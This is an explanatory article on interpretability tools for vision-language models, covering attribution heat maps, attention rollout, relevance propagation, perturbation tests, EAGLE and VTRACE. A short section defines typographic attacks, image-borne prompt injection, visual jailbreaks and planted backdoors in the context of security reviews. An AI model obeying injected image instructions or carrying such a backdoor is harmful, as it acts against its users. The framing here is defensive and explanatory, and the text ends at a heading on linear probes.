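# Interpretability tools for tracing how vision-language models reach decisions

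## How does a vision-language model get from a picture and a question to an answer?

A vision-language model (VLM) is a neural network that processes images and text together. Generative VLMs take a picture and a prompt and write text, which may be a caption, an answer, a label or a command for another program. Contrastive VLMs, of which OpenAI's CLIP is the best known, instead score how well an image and a text match. People use VLMs in medical imaging, autonomous driving and content moderation. Yang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) point out in *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models* that the models' opacity makes errors in these fields hard to diagnose. A VLM learns to answer through training, which adjusts billions of numerical weights until the answers are mostly good, rather than by following rules a programmer wrote. Interpretability tools are methods for finding out what those weights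 did with a particular input.

Suppose a user gives Gemma 3 4B, a generative VLM, a photo of a red traffic light and asks "What colour is the light?", and the model answers "Red". Gemma 3 4B is a Google model with about 4.3 billion parameters, and anyone can download its weights. Its dimensions are public, and Yang and colleagues chose it for their study.

### From pixels to visual tokens

The model first resizes the photo to 896 by 896 pixels and cuts it into a 64-by-64 grid of 4,096 patches, each 14 by 14 pixels. A vision encoder then turns each patch into a vector, a list of numbers. The encoder is a version of SigLIP with about 417 million parameters, and Google DeepMind's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) describes it as trained with a variation of CLIP's objective. Matching pictures to captions therefore shaped these vectors before any language model used them. Patches exchange information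 in each of the encoder's 27 layers, so the vector for a patch on the lit lamp also contains some information about the housing, the pole and the sky.

A connector fits the encoder's output to the language model. *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (Gu, Sie and colleagues, 2026) describes the steps for Gemma 3 4B. The connector averages neighbouring patches to shrink the 64 by 64 grid to 16 by 16, and a linear projection then maps each of the 256 remaining vectors to a width of 2,560 numbers. These 256 vectors are the visual tokens, and each represents a region of 56 by 56 pixels in the resized photo. A distant traffic light may fit inside one region, in which case the colour of its lamp shares a single vector with everything around it. Google DeepMind acknowledges that small objects can disappear at this fixed resolution, and offers an optional step called Pan &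 Scan, which cuts the picture into crops and encodes each crop at full size.

Meanwhile a tokenizer splits the question into text tokens (words or pieces of words), and the model looks up a vector of the same width, 2,560, for each. Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *LATENTLENS*, write the combined input as one sequence,

x = [p₁, …, p₂₅₆, e₁, …, eₙ],

where the p's are visual tokens and the e's are text tokens. The connector can be remarkably plain. Krojer and colleagues note that a linear map or a shallow network is enough to make a language model process images, even when training leaves the language model itself untouched.

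### From visual tokens to the word "Red"

Gemma 3 4B passes this sequence through 34 decoder layers. The vector that the model computes for one token at one layer is that token's hidden state, so the photo alone produces 256 × 34 = 8,704 of them. Every layer has two parts, an attention part and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), and each part adds an update to the hidden state it receives. Leaving out normalisation, the rule is

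h_new = h + f(h).

Researchers call the running sum the residual stream. After 34 layers, the stream at each position is the original token vector plus 68 updates. Much interpretability work relies on this additive structure because an experimenter can measure, delete or replace one update while keeping the others fixed.

The attention part moves information between positions. It consists of attention heads, and each head computes a query vector q, a key vector k and a value vector v for every position. The weight with which position i draws on position j is

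Aᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ·kⱼ/√d + Mᵢⱼ) / Σᵤ exp(qᵢ·kᵤ/√d + Mᵢᵤ),

where d is the width of the head and M is a mask: zero where i may attend to j, minus infinity where it may not. The head's output at position i is the average of the value vectors under these weights. If a head at the end of the question puts most of its weight on the visual tokens that cover the lamp, it copies information about the lamp to that position. The Gemma library's documentation lists eight heads per layer, each 256 numbers wide. (Yang and colleagues give 34 heads, which matches the number of layers and is probably a slip.)

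The MLP works on one position at a time, so no information crosses between tokens in this step. It expands the hidden state from 2,560 numbers to 10,240, applies a nonlinear function and compresses the result back to 2,560. This can transform what attention has brought in, for instance by turning information about a lit lamp's hue into a signal that favours a colour word.

After the last layer, the model multiplies the hidden state at the final position of the prompt by an output matrix. This yields one score, a logit, for each of the roughly 262,000 tokens in its vocabulary. A softmax function turns the logits into probabilities, whose ratios depend only on the differences between logits. If "Red" scores 3 points above "Green", it is e³, or about 20, times as probable. Many experiments track the gap between the logits of two candidate answers as well as the answer itself, because the gap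 can shrink considerably before the answer changes. The model picks a token, appends it to the sequence and repeats the process until it produces an end-of-answer marker.

### Why visual tokens cannot take account of the question

Language models generate text from left to right, and a causal mask normally stops each position from attending to later positions. The prompt usually puts the image before the question, so visual tokens cannot attend to the question at any layer.

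In *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations*, Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-VL-8B and SmolVLM2-2.2B the same images with different prompts of equal length. The hidden states of the visual tokens were identical at all layers when the image came before the prompt, but changed substantially when the prompt came first.

The visual tokens of the traffic-light photo therefore hold the same numbers whether the user asks "What colour is the light?" or "How many cars are waiting?" Any processing specific to the question has to happen at the text positions, which draw on the visual tokens. The last token of the prompt is the earliest position with access to both the whole picture and the whole question, which is why Zhang and colleagues take their joint measurements there. In Gemma 3, five layers in six use local attention, which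 reaches back only 1,024 tokens. An image's 256 visual tokens and a brief question fit inside that window, so all 34 layers can carry information from the image to the answer position. In a long conversation, the image may fall outside the window, leaving only the five global layers able to reach it.

*Ask Twice, Look Twice* (Abhinandan, Galeotti and colleagues, 2026) compared both orders and found that putting the question before the image moves the visual tokens towards concepts relevant to the question but lowers accuracy. On NaturalBench, a benchmark that credits a model only if it gets a whole group of related questions right, Qwen3-VL-8B solved 35.1% of groups with the question last and 27.0% with the question first. Most developers recommend putting the image first, so the visual tokens in a deployed model normally cannot draw on the question.

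Models differ in which visual tokens can attend to each other. Gemma 3 lifts the causal mask within an image, so every visual token in it can attend to every other. *Rethinking Causal Mask Attention for Vision-Language Inference* (2025) explains that LLaVA-type models treat visual tokens like text. Inside the language model, a token near the top left therefore cannot attend to one near the bottom right, although the vision encoder has already mixed information from both.

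### Other designs

Some models use cross-attention, in which the queries come from one network and the keys and values come from another network's output. T5Gemma 2, which Gu and colleagues study alongside Gemma 3, has an encoder that processes the image and the question together with no causal mask, and a decoder that uses the encoder's final states at every layer. A visual token in T5Gemma 2 can therefore change with the question. An analyst who applied the rule from Gemma 3 would look too late in the network for where the model combines the picture and the question.

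Other models add image features at several depths. Qwen3-VL takes features from three levels of its vision encoder and adds them to the hidden states of the first three language-model layers, on top of the usual visual tokens at the input (Qwen, 2025). The approach comes from an earlier model, DeepStack. The architecture alone doesn't show which entry point determines an answer, so Du, Nian and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Interpreting DeepStack-Style Vision-Language Models*. They recoloured a single object in a photo from red to blue, gave the edited version to either the input or the later entry points and the original to the rest, and asked for the object's colour. The original DeepStack model took the colour mainly from the later entry points, where the edit changed 63% of answers, compared with 5% at the input. Qwen3-VL-8B and 32B took it from the input, where the edit changed 65%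 to 74% of answers, compared with none at the later entry points.

A few recent models have no vision encoder. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) describes a 12-billion-parameter version that passes patches of 48 by 48 pixels through one matrix multiplication and then into the language model. The other sizes keep an encoder. In the 12B version, the language model's own layers must do the visual processing, and tools that inspect a vision encoder can't be used.

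Contrastive models such as CLIP differ most from the others. CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, each of which outputs one vector, and its result is the cosine similarity of the two vectors. Given the traffic-light photo and the captions "a red traffic light" and "a green traffic light", CLIP returns a score for each caption and the user's program picks the higher, so explaining the decision means explaining a score. *A Survey on Mechanistic Interpretability for Multi-Modal Foundation Models* (Lin, Basu and colleagues, 2025) lists image retrieval and classification among the uses of contrastive models. It also notes that generative VLMs are commonly built by connecting an encoder such as CLIP's to a language model. Findings about contrastive models are therefore often relevant to a component of generative ones.

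### What it can mean to explain the answer

Someone who asks why the model answered "Red" may be asking which evidence the answer depended on. Attribution methods address this by scoring each image region or word. The obvious candidate is the color of the lit lamp, but the model could have relied on the lamp's position, since red is normally at the top, or on the brake lights of the cars in front. It could also have relied on nothing in the picture, if "red" is the most common answer to such questions in its training data.

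A VLM can learn to predict text well while barely using the image. Ge, Li and Qiu (2026), in *What Does the Visual Encoder Buy?*, trained small VLMs without vision encoders and measured how much worse they predicted text when a uniform grey image replaced the real one. On document images, one model's prediction error fell from 2.35 to 1.52 nats (a logarithmic unit) during training, yet replacing the image never raised the error by more than 0.11 nats. Nearly all of the improvement came from learning patterns in text. The same model with a pretrained encoder depended on the image far more, so the result does not describe VLMs in general, but it does mean that good output is weak evidence that a model used the image.

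Researchers may instead want to know what information the model holds. A probe, which is a small classifier trained on hidden states, might recover the lamp's colour from the visual tokens nearly every time. This would show that the colour is available, but not that the answer came from it, because, as *Mechanistic Interpretability Meets Vision Language Models* warns, a model may encode information that it does not use for its predictions. Zhang and colleagues found a related limit. They trained probes to pick out the one unsafe combination of scene and request in a group of four, and a probe on Qwen3-VL-8B's joint state ranked it first in 95.8% of groups. A probe on image and text states that the model had computed separately, and that the researchers had joined end to end, did so in 93.0%. The high score is therefore weak evidence that the model itself combines image and text.

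The question may instead be how the model computed the answer from the evidence, including which attention heads moved the colour from the visual tokens to the last position and which MLPs raised the logit for "Red". Activation patching, which copies an internal state from one run of the model into another, is one way to find out. A full explanation would answer all three questions, but most tools answer only one, and people often present an answer to one as an answer to another.

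### Correlational and causal evidence

Correlational evidence comes from only observing that something inside the model varies with the output. A researcher gets causal evidence by changing one thing, keeping the rest fixed and measuring the effect on the output. Lin and colleagues draw the same distinction between passive diagnostic tools, such as probes, and methods that perturb the model's internal states.

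Abhinandan and colleagues studied question order in Qwen3-VL-8B by measuring attention and then blocking it. The answer position's attention to the question peaked at 0.068 when the question came first and at 0.148 when it came last. This suggests that the model makes little use of an early question, but a small attention weight may still carry decisive information. They therefore blocked attention from the answer position to the question at all 36 layers, by setting the mask to minus infinity, for 250 yes-or-no items. Accuracy fell by 5.6 percentage points when the question came last and did not fall when it came first. As a control, they blocked the answer position's attention to a random stretch of text of the same size, which changed accuracy by less than one point.

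Causal results can also be misread. In the same experiment, when the question came last, cutting the answer position's direct connection to the image did not change accuracy. The image could still have influenced the answer, because the intervention cut only the direct route. The question tokens sit between the image and the answer and have access to the image, so its content can reach the answer through them.

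The choice of replacement image can also affect the result. Ge and colleagues point out that no model has seen a uniform grey image in training, so a model might do badly on one merely because it is strange. They repeated the measurement using a different image of the same type instead. On document images, the loss for the model with an encoder rose by 0.89 nats, compared with 0.82 using the grey image. For the model without an encoder, it rose by 0.09, compared with 0.10. With either replacement, the loss rose much more for the model with an encoder.

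### Faithfulness and plausibility

An explanation is faithful to the degree that it matches what the model relied on, and plausible to the degree that it convinces a person. A heat map that highlights the red lamp of the traffic light is highly plausible, but it is unfaithful if the model answered from the lamp's position in the housing. A map that highlights the housing would look like a fault in the tool, but it might be faithful. To check which map is faithful, a tester could edit the photo so that the top lamp shines green and see whether the answer changes.

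Plausibility is much easier to measure than faithfulness, and the two are easily confused. For example, Krojer and colleagues count a visual token as interpretable when the language model GPT-5, which they checked against human annotators, judges that a retrieved word fits the image region. That is a reasonable test for learning what visual tokens encode, but it does not show whether any later computation used the token.

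### Attacks, reviews and access

The difference matters in practice when someone tries to make the model fail. A typographic attack puts misleading text into an image so that the model follows the text instead of the object. An image-borne prompt injection is a set of instructions, hidden or visible in an image, that a model follows although its user did not give them. A visual jailbreak is an image designed to make a model produce content that its safety training would otherwise lead it to refuse. A backdoor is a behaviour that an attacker plants in the model, usually through its training data, and that appears only when an input contains a chosen trigger.

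A security review assesses whether a system is safe to deploy when people try to misuse or deceive it. A reviewer with black-box access can only send inputs and read outputs, while one with white-box access can also read and change the weights and hidden states.

Researchers can do white-box work on Gemma 3 and Qwen3-VL because the developers publish the weights. With a closed model, an outside reviewer can paint over an object in the picture and ask the question again, but cannot train a probe on the model's hidden states, cut an attention connection or patch an activation unless the developer provides the necessary access.

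## Which parts of the image and the prompt did the answer depend on?

The scores from an attribution method form a heat map when laid over the picture. For the traffic-light photo, a map over Gemma 3 4B's visual tokens has 16 by 16 cells, and each word of the question can also have a score. The methods define dependence on a region or a word differently. Gradient methods measure how sensitive a logit is to tiny changes, while attention methods follow the weights the model uses to copy information between positions. Relevance propagation combines the two. Perturbation methods hide part of the input and run the model again.

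### Gradients

The gradient of a logit with respect to an input is the rate at which the logit changes when that input changes slightly. If y is the logit for "Red" and xᵢ is the value of one pixel, then ∂y/∂xᵢ is the simplest attribution score, and one backward pass through the network computes it for every pixel. Maps built from pixel gradients show fine detail but often fail to separate one answer from another. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) shows a photo of a cat and a dog where such a method gives nearly the same map for both animals.

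Their own method, Grad-CAM, uses a late layer of a convolutional network, an image network that slides small filters over the picture. Each filter k produces a feature map Aᵏ, a coarse grid that records where the filter responded. Grad-CAM averages the gradient of the score yᶜ for class c over the Z positions of the grid,

αₖᶜ = (1/Z) Σᵢ Σⱼ ∂yᶜ/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ,

and uses these averages as weights when it adds up the feature maps:

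Lᶜ = ReLU(Σₖ αₖᶜ Aᵏ).

ReLU sets negative values to zero. Selvaraju and colleagues drop these values because they probably mark evidence for other classes, and without this step the maps sometimes spread beyond the object. The score yᶜ can be any differentiable output, including a word in a caption, so the idea extends to generative VLMs. But a transformer has no convolutional feature maps, so an analyst has to choose which attention maps or hidden states to use instead.

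Gradients also describe only the effects of small changes. If the model already assigns a probability near 1 to the light being red, dimming the lamp slightly may barely change the logit, even though removing the lamp would change the answer.

### Attention maps and rollout

An attention map takes almost no extra compute because the model already calculates its attention weights. The usual method takes the weights from the answer position to the visual tokens, averages them over the heads and overlays them on the image. *LVLM-Interpret* (Ben Melech Stan, Aflalo and colleagues, 2024) presents an interactive tool that displays these maps for LLaVA, layer by layer and head by head.

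A large attention weight on a token does not necessarily mean that the answer depended on it. The head multiplies each weight by a value vector, so a token with a tiny value vector adds very little to the head's output even if its weight is large. Later layers may amplify, transform or cancel whatever the token contributes. In the upper layers, the hidden state at the lamp's position also contains information from other positions, so it no longer represents only the lamp.

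Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, measured how much this mixing matters. They trained a six-layer text transformer to predict whether the next verb should be singular or plural. They then replaced each word in turn with an unknown-word marker and recorded how much the probability of the correct answer changed. The final layer's attention weights had a rank correlation of only 0.29 with these changes. In most layers above the first, the weights were close to uniform.

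Their remedy, attention rollout, follows attention back to the input. At each layer l it mixes the head-averaged attention matrix Āˡ with the identity matrix I, which stands for the content that the residual stream carries forward at the same position. It then multiplies the matrices of all L layers:

Âˡ = 0.5 Āˡ + 0.5 I,  R = Âᴸ · Âᴸ⁻¹ · … · Â¹.

Each entry of R is the sum of the weights of all routes from one input token to one final position, where a route's weight is the product of the weights of its links. The correlation rose to 0.71, but the improvement did not carry over to every task. On a model that classified the sentiment of sentences, rollout's correlation with gradient scores was 0.13, compared with 0.09 for raw attention.

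Rollout still leaves out the value vectors and the MLPs, and it always gives the residual stream a weight of one half, whatever its actual share. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) therefore treats rollout's "information flow" as a property of the multiplied matrices, distinct from what happens to the hidden states. Rollout also estimates contributions regardless of which class has the highest logit, as *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) notes, so the traffic-light photo would get the same map for "Red" as for "Green".

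In generative models, a token's position in the sequence can affect the rollout map independently of its content. Abnar and Zuidema tested a model without a causal mask and warned that, with one, rollout would favour early tokens, since every later position can attend to them. When *AtMan* (2023) applied rollout to a generative VLM, large artefacts appeared instead at the last two image patches, possibly also because of the mask.

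### The dispute over attention as explanation

The best-known objection to attention maps comes from text models. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, reasoned that if attention weights explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of importance, and different weights should produce a different prediction. They tested recurrent networks, which read text word by word, with an attention layer on top. Neither expectation held consistently. For one negative film review, the model put much of its weight on the word "waste". Jain and Wallace constructed alternative weights that favoured other words, including "was", and the prediction stayed the same to two decimal places. Shuffling the weights changed the output by a median of 0.006.

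In their recurrent models, attention correlated only weakly with gradient scores, at about 0.4 on film-review sentences and 0.1 on newsgroup posts. In simpler models that processed each word separately, the correlations were about 0.7 and 0.65. Attention was therefore a better guide when each vector still represented a single word, which fits Abnar and Zuidema's diagnosis.

In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied that whether attention counts as an explanation depends on how one defines explanation, and that a fair test has to take the whole model into account. Jain and Wallace had changed the attention weights while keeping the rest of a trained network fixed, a combination that training might never produce. Wiegreffe and Pinter instead trained entire models to attend differently while making similar predictions. They found such models, but the resulting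 attention weights did poorly on a simple diagnostic test of their usefulness. They concluded that the earlier experiments did not disprove the value of attention as an explanation.

*The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) argues that other methods already exist for scoring input tokens faithfully, and that nobody has given a reason to prefer attention for this. The argument is stronger for a VLM, because its dozens of layers leave far more room for a token's attention weight to differ from its contribution to the answer. Attention is still useful for generating hypotheses. A weight of zero rules out a direct transfer through that head, and a large weight suggests which connection to cut, as Abhinandan and colleagues did in their study of question order.

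### Relevance propagation

Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2021), in *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers*, used gradients to decide which attention weights to count. For each layer, they compute

Ā = meanₕ((∇A ⊙ A)⁺), with ∇A = ∂y/∂A,

where ⊙ multiplies the two matrices entry by entry, ⁺ sets negative results to zero and the mean runs over the heads. A large attention weight now counts only if increasing it would raise the score y of the chosen answer, so "Red" and "Green" can have different maps.

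The method starts with R = I, because each token contains only its own information before the first layer. It then goes through the layers in order and applies

R ← R + Ā·R.

The second term carries over the scores that the attended tokens had already accumulated. After the last layer, the row of R for the answer position holds a score for every image and text token. One matrix is enough when image and text share a sequence, as they do in Gemma 3 and LLaVA. For models with cross-attention, Chefer and colleagues use additional update rules and separate matrices for influence within each modality and between the two.

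They tested models that pick an answer or detect objects. Ben Melech Stan and colleagues adapted the method to LLaVA-1.5-7B, which writes text, and used it to compare the relevance of the image with that of the prompt. In one example, they showed LLaVA a photo of a garbage truck and asked whether its door was open and, separately, whether it was closed. LLaVA said yes both times, and the text tokens had higher relevance than the image tokens for the words "open" and "closed" in its answers. In another example, they recoloured a man's yellow shirt purple and then green. The answers matched the shirt's colour in each version, and most of the relevance fell on the image.

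These examples suggest the method could flag answers that merely echo the question. They don't show how reliably it would do so, because Ben Melech Stan and colleagues don report how often low image relevance predicts such errors. Rewording the question, rather than the method, exposed the contradiction about the truck, and anyone can run that check without access to the model's weights.

The tool can also draw a causal graph. For the word "yellow", it takes the 50 visual tokens with the highest attention and uses the last layer's attention matrix to infer a small set whose removal should change the word. Although the graph is called causal, it predicts this effect from observed attention weights. Testing the prediction would require hiding those tokens and running the model again.

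### Hiding parts of the input

Perturbation methods carry out that kind of test. If x is the full input and y the original answer, the simplest score for part i is

sᵢ = log p(y | x) − log p(y | x without i).

Suppose covering the lamp lowers the probability of "Red" from 0.9 to 0.3. The lamp's score is then log 3, or about 1.1. This is causal evidence that the answer depended on that part of the input, and a reviewer can obtain it without the model's weights if the provider reports token probabilities.

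Hiding one part at a time gives misleading scores when two parts can substitute for each other. If the junction has two red lights, covering either one leaves the answer unchanged, so both score close to zero even though the model may rely entirely on the pair. Testing every combination of hidden parts is feasible only for very small inputs, since N parts have 2ᴺ combinations. Two standard methods, LIME and SHAP, therefore test a sample of them. LIME fits a simple model to the sampled results, and SHAP estimates each part's average effect across combinations. *AtMan* estimates that these methods need several hundred thousand runs of the model per explanation and describes this as impractical for large language models.

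Qin, Sloan and colleagues (2026), in *LEMON*, reduced that cost for inputs that combine modalities. Their method samples masks z, in which zⱼ is 1 if part j stays and 0 if it disappears, and fits

g(z) = β₀ + Σⱼ βⱼzⱼ

to the model's outputs. Samples closer to the original input count for more. A penalty pushes the coefficients of unimportant parts, or of an entire unimportant modality, towards zero. The size of βⱼ then gives the importance of one part, and the combined size of a modality's coefficients gives the importance of that modality. LEMON needed 35 to 67 times fewer runs than strong multimodal alternatives. Its tests of question answering used CLIP and LXMERT, which score candidate answers, so they leave its performance on generative VLMs open. A linear formula also has no term for the two red lights as a pair and can only divide the credit between them.

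### Insertion and deletion tests

Researchers don't know which regions a VLM really used, so they usually judge an attribution map by how the probability of the model's original answer changes when they hide or restore regions. In a deletion test, they hide the regions in order, starting with the highest score, and record the probability after each step. If the ranking is faithful, the probability should fall quickly, so a smaller area under the curve is better. In an insertion test, they start with everything hidden and restore the regions in the same order. The probability should then recover quickly, so a larger area is better.

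Chefer and colleagues used a variant that tracks accuracy. They removed image patches from the input of ViT, an image classifier, once starting with the most relevant patches and once with the least relevant. The table gives the area under the accuracy curve for four methods.

| Method | Most relevant removed first (lower is better) | Least relevant removed first (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
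| Grad-CAM | 34.06 | 41.52 |
| Raw attention, last layer | 23.99 | 45.55 |
| Attention rollout | 20.05 | 53.10 |
| Gradient-weighted relevance | 17.32 | 54.61 |

Relevance propagation did best of the four and Grad-CAM worst, although Grad-CAM was designed for convolutional networks.

A photo with half its regions blanked out is unlike anything the model saw in training, a serious weakness that the tests share with Ge and colleagues' grey images. If the probability of "Red" drops, the model may have lost its evidence or may be reacting to a strange picture, and the curve looks the same in both cases. Covering a region can also add evidence, since a black patch over the lamp looks much like a lamp that is switched off. Blurring produces a more natural picture but may leave a red glow behind. No filling is neutral, so a ranking deserves more trust if it stays much the same under several fillings.

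Some researchers instead check whether the map covers the object the model named. Liang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Multimodal LLMs via Intra-Modal Token Interactions*, did this for captions by Qwen2-VL-2B, scoring the overlap between maps and object outlines. Grad-CAM reached 21.2%, raw attention 8.2% and rollout 5.7%. Overlap measures plausibility rather than faithfulness. If a model wrote "surfboard" because it recognised waves and a wetsuit, a faithful map would highlight those and score badly.

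### Searching for the regions that matter

Chen, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Where MLLMs Attend and What They Rely On*, turned the ideas behind insertion and deletion into a search. Their method, EAGLE, divides the image into a set V of superpixels, which are small areas of similar colour. The main experiments used 64. For the answer tokens yₜ that the user wants explained, EAGLE scores a set of regions S as

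F(S) = Σₜ p(yₜ | S) + Σₜ [1 − p(yₜ | V∖S)].

The first sum is high if S alone is enough for the model to produce those tokens, and the second is high if the rest of the image, V∖S, is not enough. In every run, the model also has the prompt and the earlier words of its answer. EAGLE starts with no regions and keeps adding the one that raises F most until it has ranked them all. With 64 regions, it compares 64 + 63 + … + 1 = 2,080 candidate sets.

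The same ranking, π, helps to separate reliance on the image from reliance on text. EAGLE reveals the regions in that order and calculates

Iₜ = Σᵣ [p(yₜ | first r regions of π) − minⱼ p(yₜ | first j regions of π)].

A token that follows from the preceding text, such as the second half of a split word, has a steady probability and a score near zero. If a token depends on the image, its probability is well above its minimum for much of the sequence. Chen and colleagues prefer this score to comparing the full image with no image, because the probability can rise as regions appear and then fall again, so a comparison of the two end points may miss a strong effect. However, a token that needs many regions at once, as a count of cars might, gets a low score even though it depends on the image, because its probability rises late.

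On captions, EAGLE beat the better of two gradient-based rivals by an average of 20.0% on insertion and 13.4% on deletion. With Qwen2.5-VL 7B, for example, it scored 0.701 on insertion, against 0.561 for the best rival. For question answering, the headline gains of 20.6% on insertion and 8.1% on deletion cover only "sensitive" tokens, which changed markedly when the researchers masked the whole image. For complete answers, EAGLE led by 2.6% to 9.0% on insertion and roughly 3% to 5% on deletion. Chen and colleagues attribute these smaller gains to the large share of each answer that comes from reasoning and language patterns.

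EAGLE has an advantage in these comparisons because its objective, F, closely resembles the tests. When Chen and colleagues searched with only the first half of F, insertion stayed high at 0.698, but deletion worsened from 0.460 to 0.525. With only the second half, deletion stayed at 0.461, but insertion fell from 0.701 to 0.618. Each half mainly improved the score on the test it resembles. The scores therefore show that the search works, but they are little independent evidence of faithfulness, and any distortion from unnatural images affects both the method and its evaluation. The search is also slow, taking about 436 seconds per caption on Qwen2.5-VL 7B, although it needs far less memory than the gradient methods.

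The experiments on hallucinated objects are a more direct check because the written answer changes. LLaVA-1.5 reported a snowboard in a photo that contained a surfboard, and EAGLE traced the error to the surfboard. InternVL3.5 missed a spoon partly hidden by a fork, but recognised it once the researchers removed the head of the fork. Such an edit shows that a region can change the answer, though a search through many edits may also find one that changes it by making the picture look strange.

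### Tracing evidence through written reasoning

Many VLMs now write out their reasoning before they answer. The final answer may then draw mostly on words the model has just written, and a method that measures only direct influence will attribute the answer to those words instead of the image. *Tracing the Evidence* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents VTRACE, which follows influence back through the written reasoning.

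VTRACE first scores every pair of tokens in the sequence, including image, prompt and generated tokens. For layer l and head h, let fᵢ be the vector that token i offers to later positions, after the head's output projection. VTRACE subtracts the average over all tokens of the same modality,

f̃ᵢ = fᵢ − mean(f over i's modality),

which leaves what distinguishes one patch from the other patches, or one prompt word from the other words. It then measures how well this vector aligns with Δⱼ, the total update that attention makes at the later token j:

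Wᵢⱼ = (1/L) Σₗ [Σₕ αⱼᵢ ⟨f̃ᵢ, Δⱼ⟩]⁺ / ‖Δⱼ‖.

Here αⱼᵢ is the attention weight, ⟨ , ⟩ is the inner product and L is the number of layers. Unlike raw attention, W reflects what a head moves as well as how strongly it attends. It discards negative contributions, so it omits evidence against an answer.

The second stage adds up all paths. After dividing W by its largest entry to get Ŵ, VTRACE computes

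R = γŴ + γ²Ŵ² + γ³Ŵ³ + … = (I − γŴ)⁻¹ − I.

The matrix Ŵ² contains all paths with one intermediate token, Ŵ³ all paths with two, and so on. The path weight γ controls how heavily long paths count. Influence runs only from earlier to later tokens, so no path can be longer than the sequence. The sum therefore has finitely many terms, and a single matrix inversion computes it exactly.

Suppose a patch has a link of 0.8 to a word in the reasoning, the word has a link of 1.0 to the answer, and the patch has a direct link of 0.1 to the answer. With γ = 0.5, the direct path contributes 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05, and the path through the word contributes 0.5² × 0.8 × 1.0 = 0.20, four times as much. With VTRACE's default of γ = 1, the two paths would contribute 0.1 and 0.8.

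To get one score per token, VTRACE multiplies its outgoing influence on the chosen output by one plus its incoming influence from earlier tokens:

uᵣ = (1 + In(r)) × Out(r).

In one of Yuan and colleagues' examples, the key evidence was an officer's cap, which influenced the output through words such as "wearing" and "badge". Direct attribution ranked the cap 164th of 176 image patches. Following only the strongest path raised it to 51st, and adding up all paths raised it to 2nd. In a broader measurement, the image's share of the attribution for the answer rose from 0.7% when counting only direct links to 8.5% when counting all paths.

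Like rollout, the sum over paths assumes that each token passes on the same information it received. But a patch may pass a colour to the word "wearing", and "wearing" may pass only grammatical information to the answer. Multiplying the two links still credits the patch, because each link measures only how much influence passes, not what information it carries.

### Dividing the credit between image and text

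The scores of image patches and words are not directly comparable, and Yuan and colleagues found that existing methods put few patches near the top when ranking both together. VTRACE's third stage corrects this imbalance with Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among its contributors, which here are the image and the prompt text.

VTRACE replaces the image tokens with padding and records the drop in the response's log-probability, D_I. It does the same for the text, D_T, and for both together, D_B. The shares are

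φ_I = ½(D_I + D_B − D_T) and φ_T = ½(D_T + D_B − D_I).

In a made-up example, hiding the image causes a loss of 2, hiding the text causes a loss of 3, and hiding both causes a loss of 4. Hiding the image adds 2 if it is hidden first but only 4 − 3 = 1 if the text is already hidden, so the image's share is the average, 1.5. Hiding the text adds 3 if it is hidden first and 4 − 2 = 2 if it is hidden second, so its share is 2.5. The two shares add up to the joint loss of 4. The separate losses add up to 5 because the image and text partly duplicate each other, and the rule divides that overlap equally between them.

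VTRACE then multiplies all image scores by one factor so that the ratio of the image total to the text total equals φ_I : φ_T, here 1.5 to 2.5. If the uncorrected totals were 1 for the image and 9 for the text, the factor would be 5.4. The ranking of the patches stays the same. VTRACE skips this stage when either share is zero or negative, which can happen if hiding the image makes the response more likely.

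Yuan and colleagues compared VTRACE with seven other methods on six visual reasoning benchmarks, using Qwen3-VL-8B. When they ranked image and text together, VTRACE's average insertion score was 7.1% higher than that of the best rival on each benchmark, and its deletion score was 18.0% lower. When they ranked image patches alone, the gains were 6.8% and 9.3%. Most of the benefit came from adding up paths. Removing that stage lowered the joint insertion score from 0.610 to 0.470, while removing the Shapley correction lowered it only to 0.602. On another model, InternVL3.5-8B, plain rollout had a slightly better insertion score than VTRACE for image patches on one benchmark, 0.622 against 0.617.

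Rollout's ranking depends heavily on the choice of test. It came near the bottom in Liang and colleagues' overlap scores for Qwen2-VL-2B. On MMMU, a benchmark of university-level questions, it had the best image insertion score of the seven older methods that Yuan and colleagues tested on Qwen3-VL-8B, but four of those methods beat it on deletion.

Yuan and colleagues blurred image regions instead of blanking them, which makes the pictures less strange. But they measured the probability of the model's entire original response, keeping its earlier words in place at every step. The model could therefore predict much of the later text, including the answer, from reasoning it had written while the image was intact. A high score means that VTRACE found the parts of the input that support the whole response, which may not be the parts that would change the final answer if the model answered from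 scratch. VTRACE also performed about as well on wrong answers as on right ones, so a clear map doesn't indicate that an answer is correct.

VTRACE also depends on what the model writes, whether or not that reasoning reflects how the model reached its answer. In one billiards picture, VTRACE highlighted the player and the edge of the table as well as the important balls. Yuan and colleagues take this as a sign that VTRACE can miss important regions when the written reasoning does not clearly reflect them.

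### What a heat map leaves out

Even a perfectly faithful heat map shows only which parts of the image the answer depended on and how much. A map that highlights the lit lamp doesn't show whether the model relied on the lamp's colour or its position. If a map highlights a sticker with the word "green" on it, the model may have read the word or only detected a green sticker, and someone investigating a typographic attack needs to know which. Editing the photo can separate such possibilities, but only those that the tester has thought of.

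A map also doesn't show how the model combined the parts. Either of two highlighted regions may have been enough for the answer, or the model may have had to compare them. Agarwal, in *Towards Trustworthy Multimodal AI Systems*, considers heat maps and token scores insufficient for multimodal models and calls for explanations that show how image and text interact. For the question "Is the car to the left of the bus?", a map may highlight the car, the bus and the word "left" whether the model answers yes or no, because the relation that decides the answer has no region of its own.

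## What can be read from the model's internal states?

If Gemma 3 4B registered the lamp's colour in the traffic-light photo, that information is somewhere in the 8,704 hidden states it computes for the photo. Each state is a list of 2,560 numbers that a person can't interpret directly. A probe learns from labelled examples how to extract one chosen fact from such a list. A lens needs no labels because it compares the list with vectors that already correspond to known words.

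### Building a linear probe

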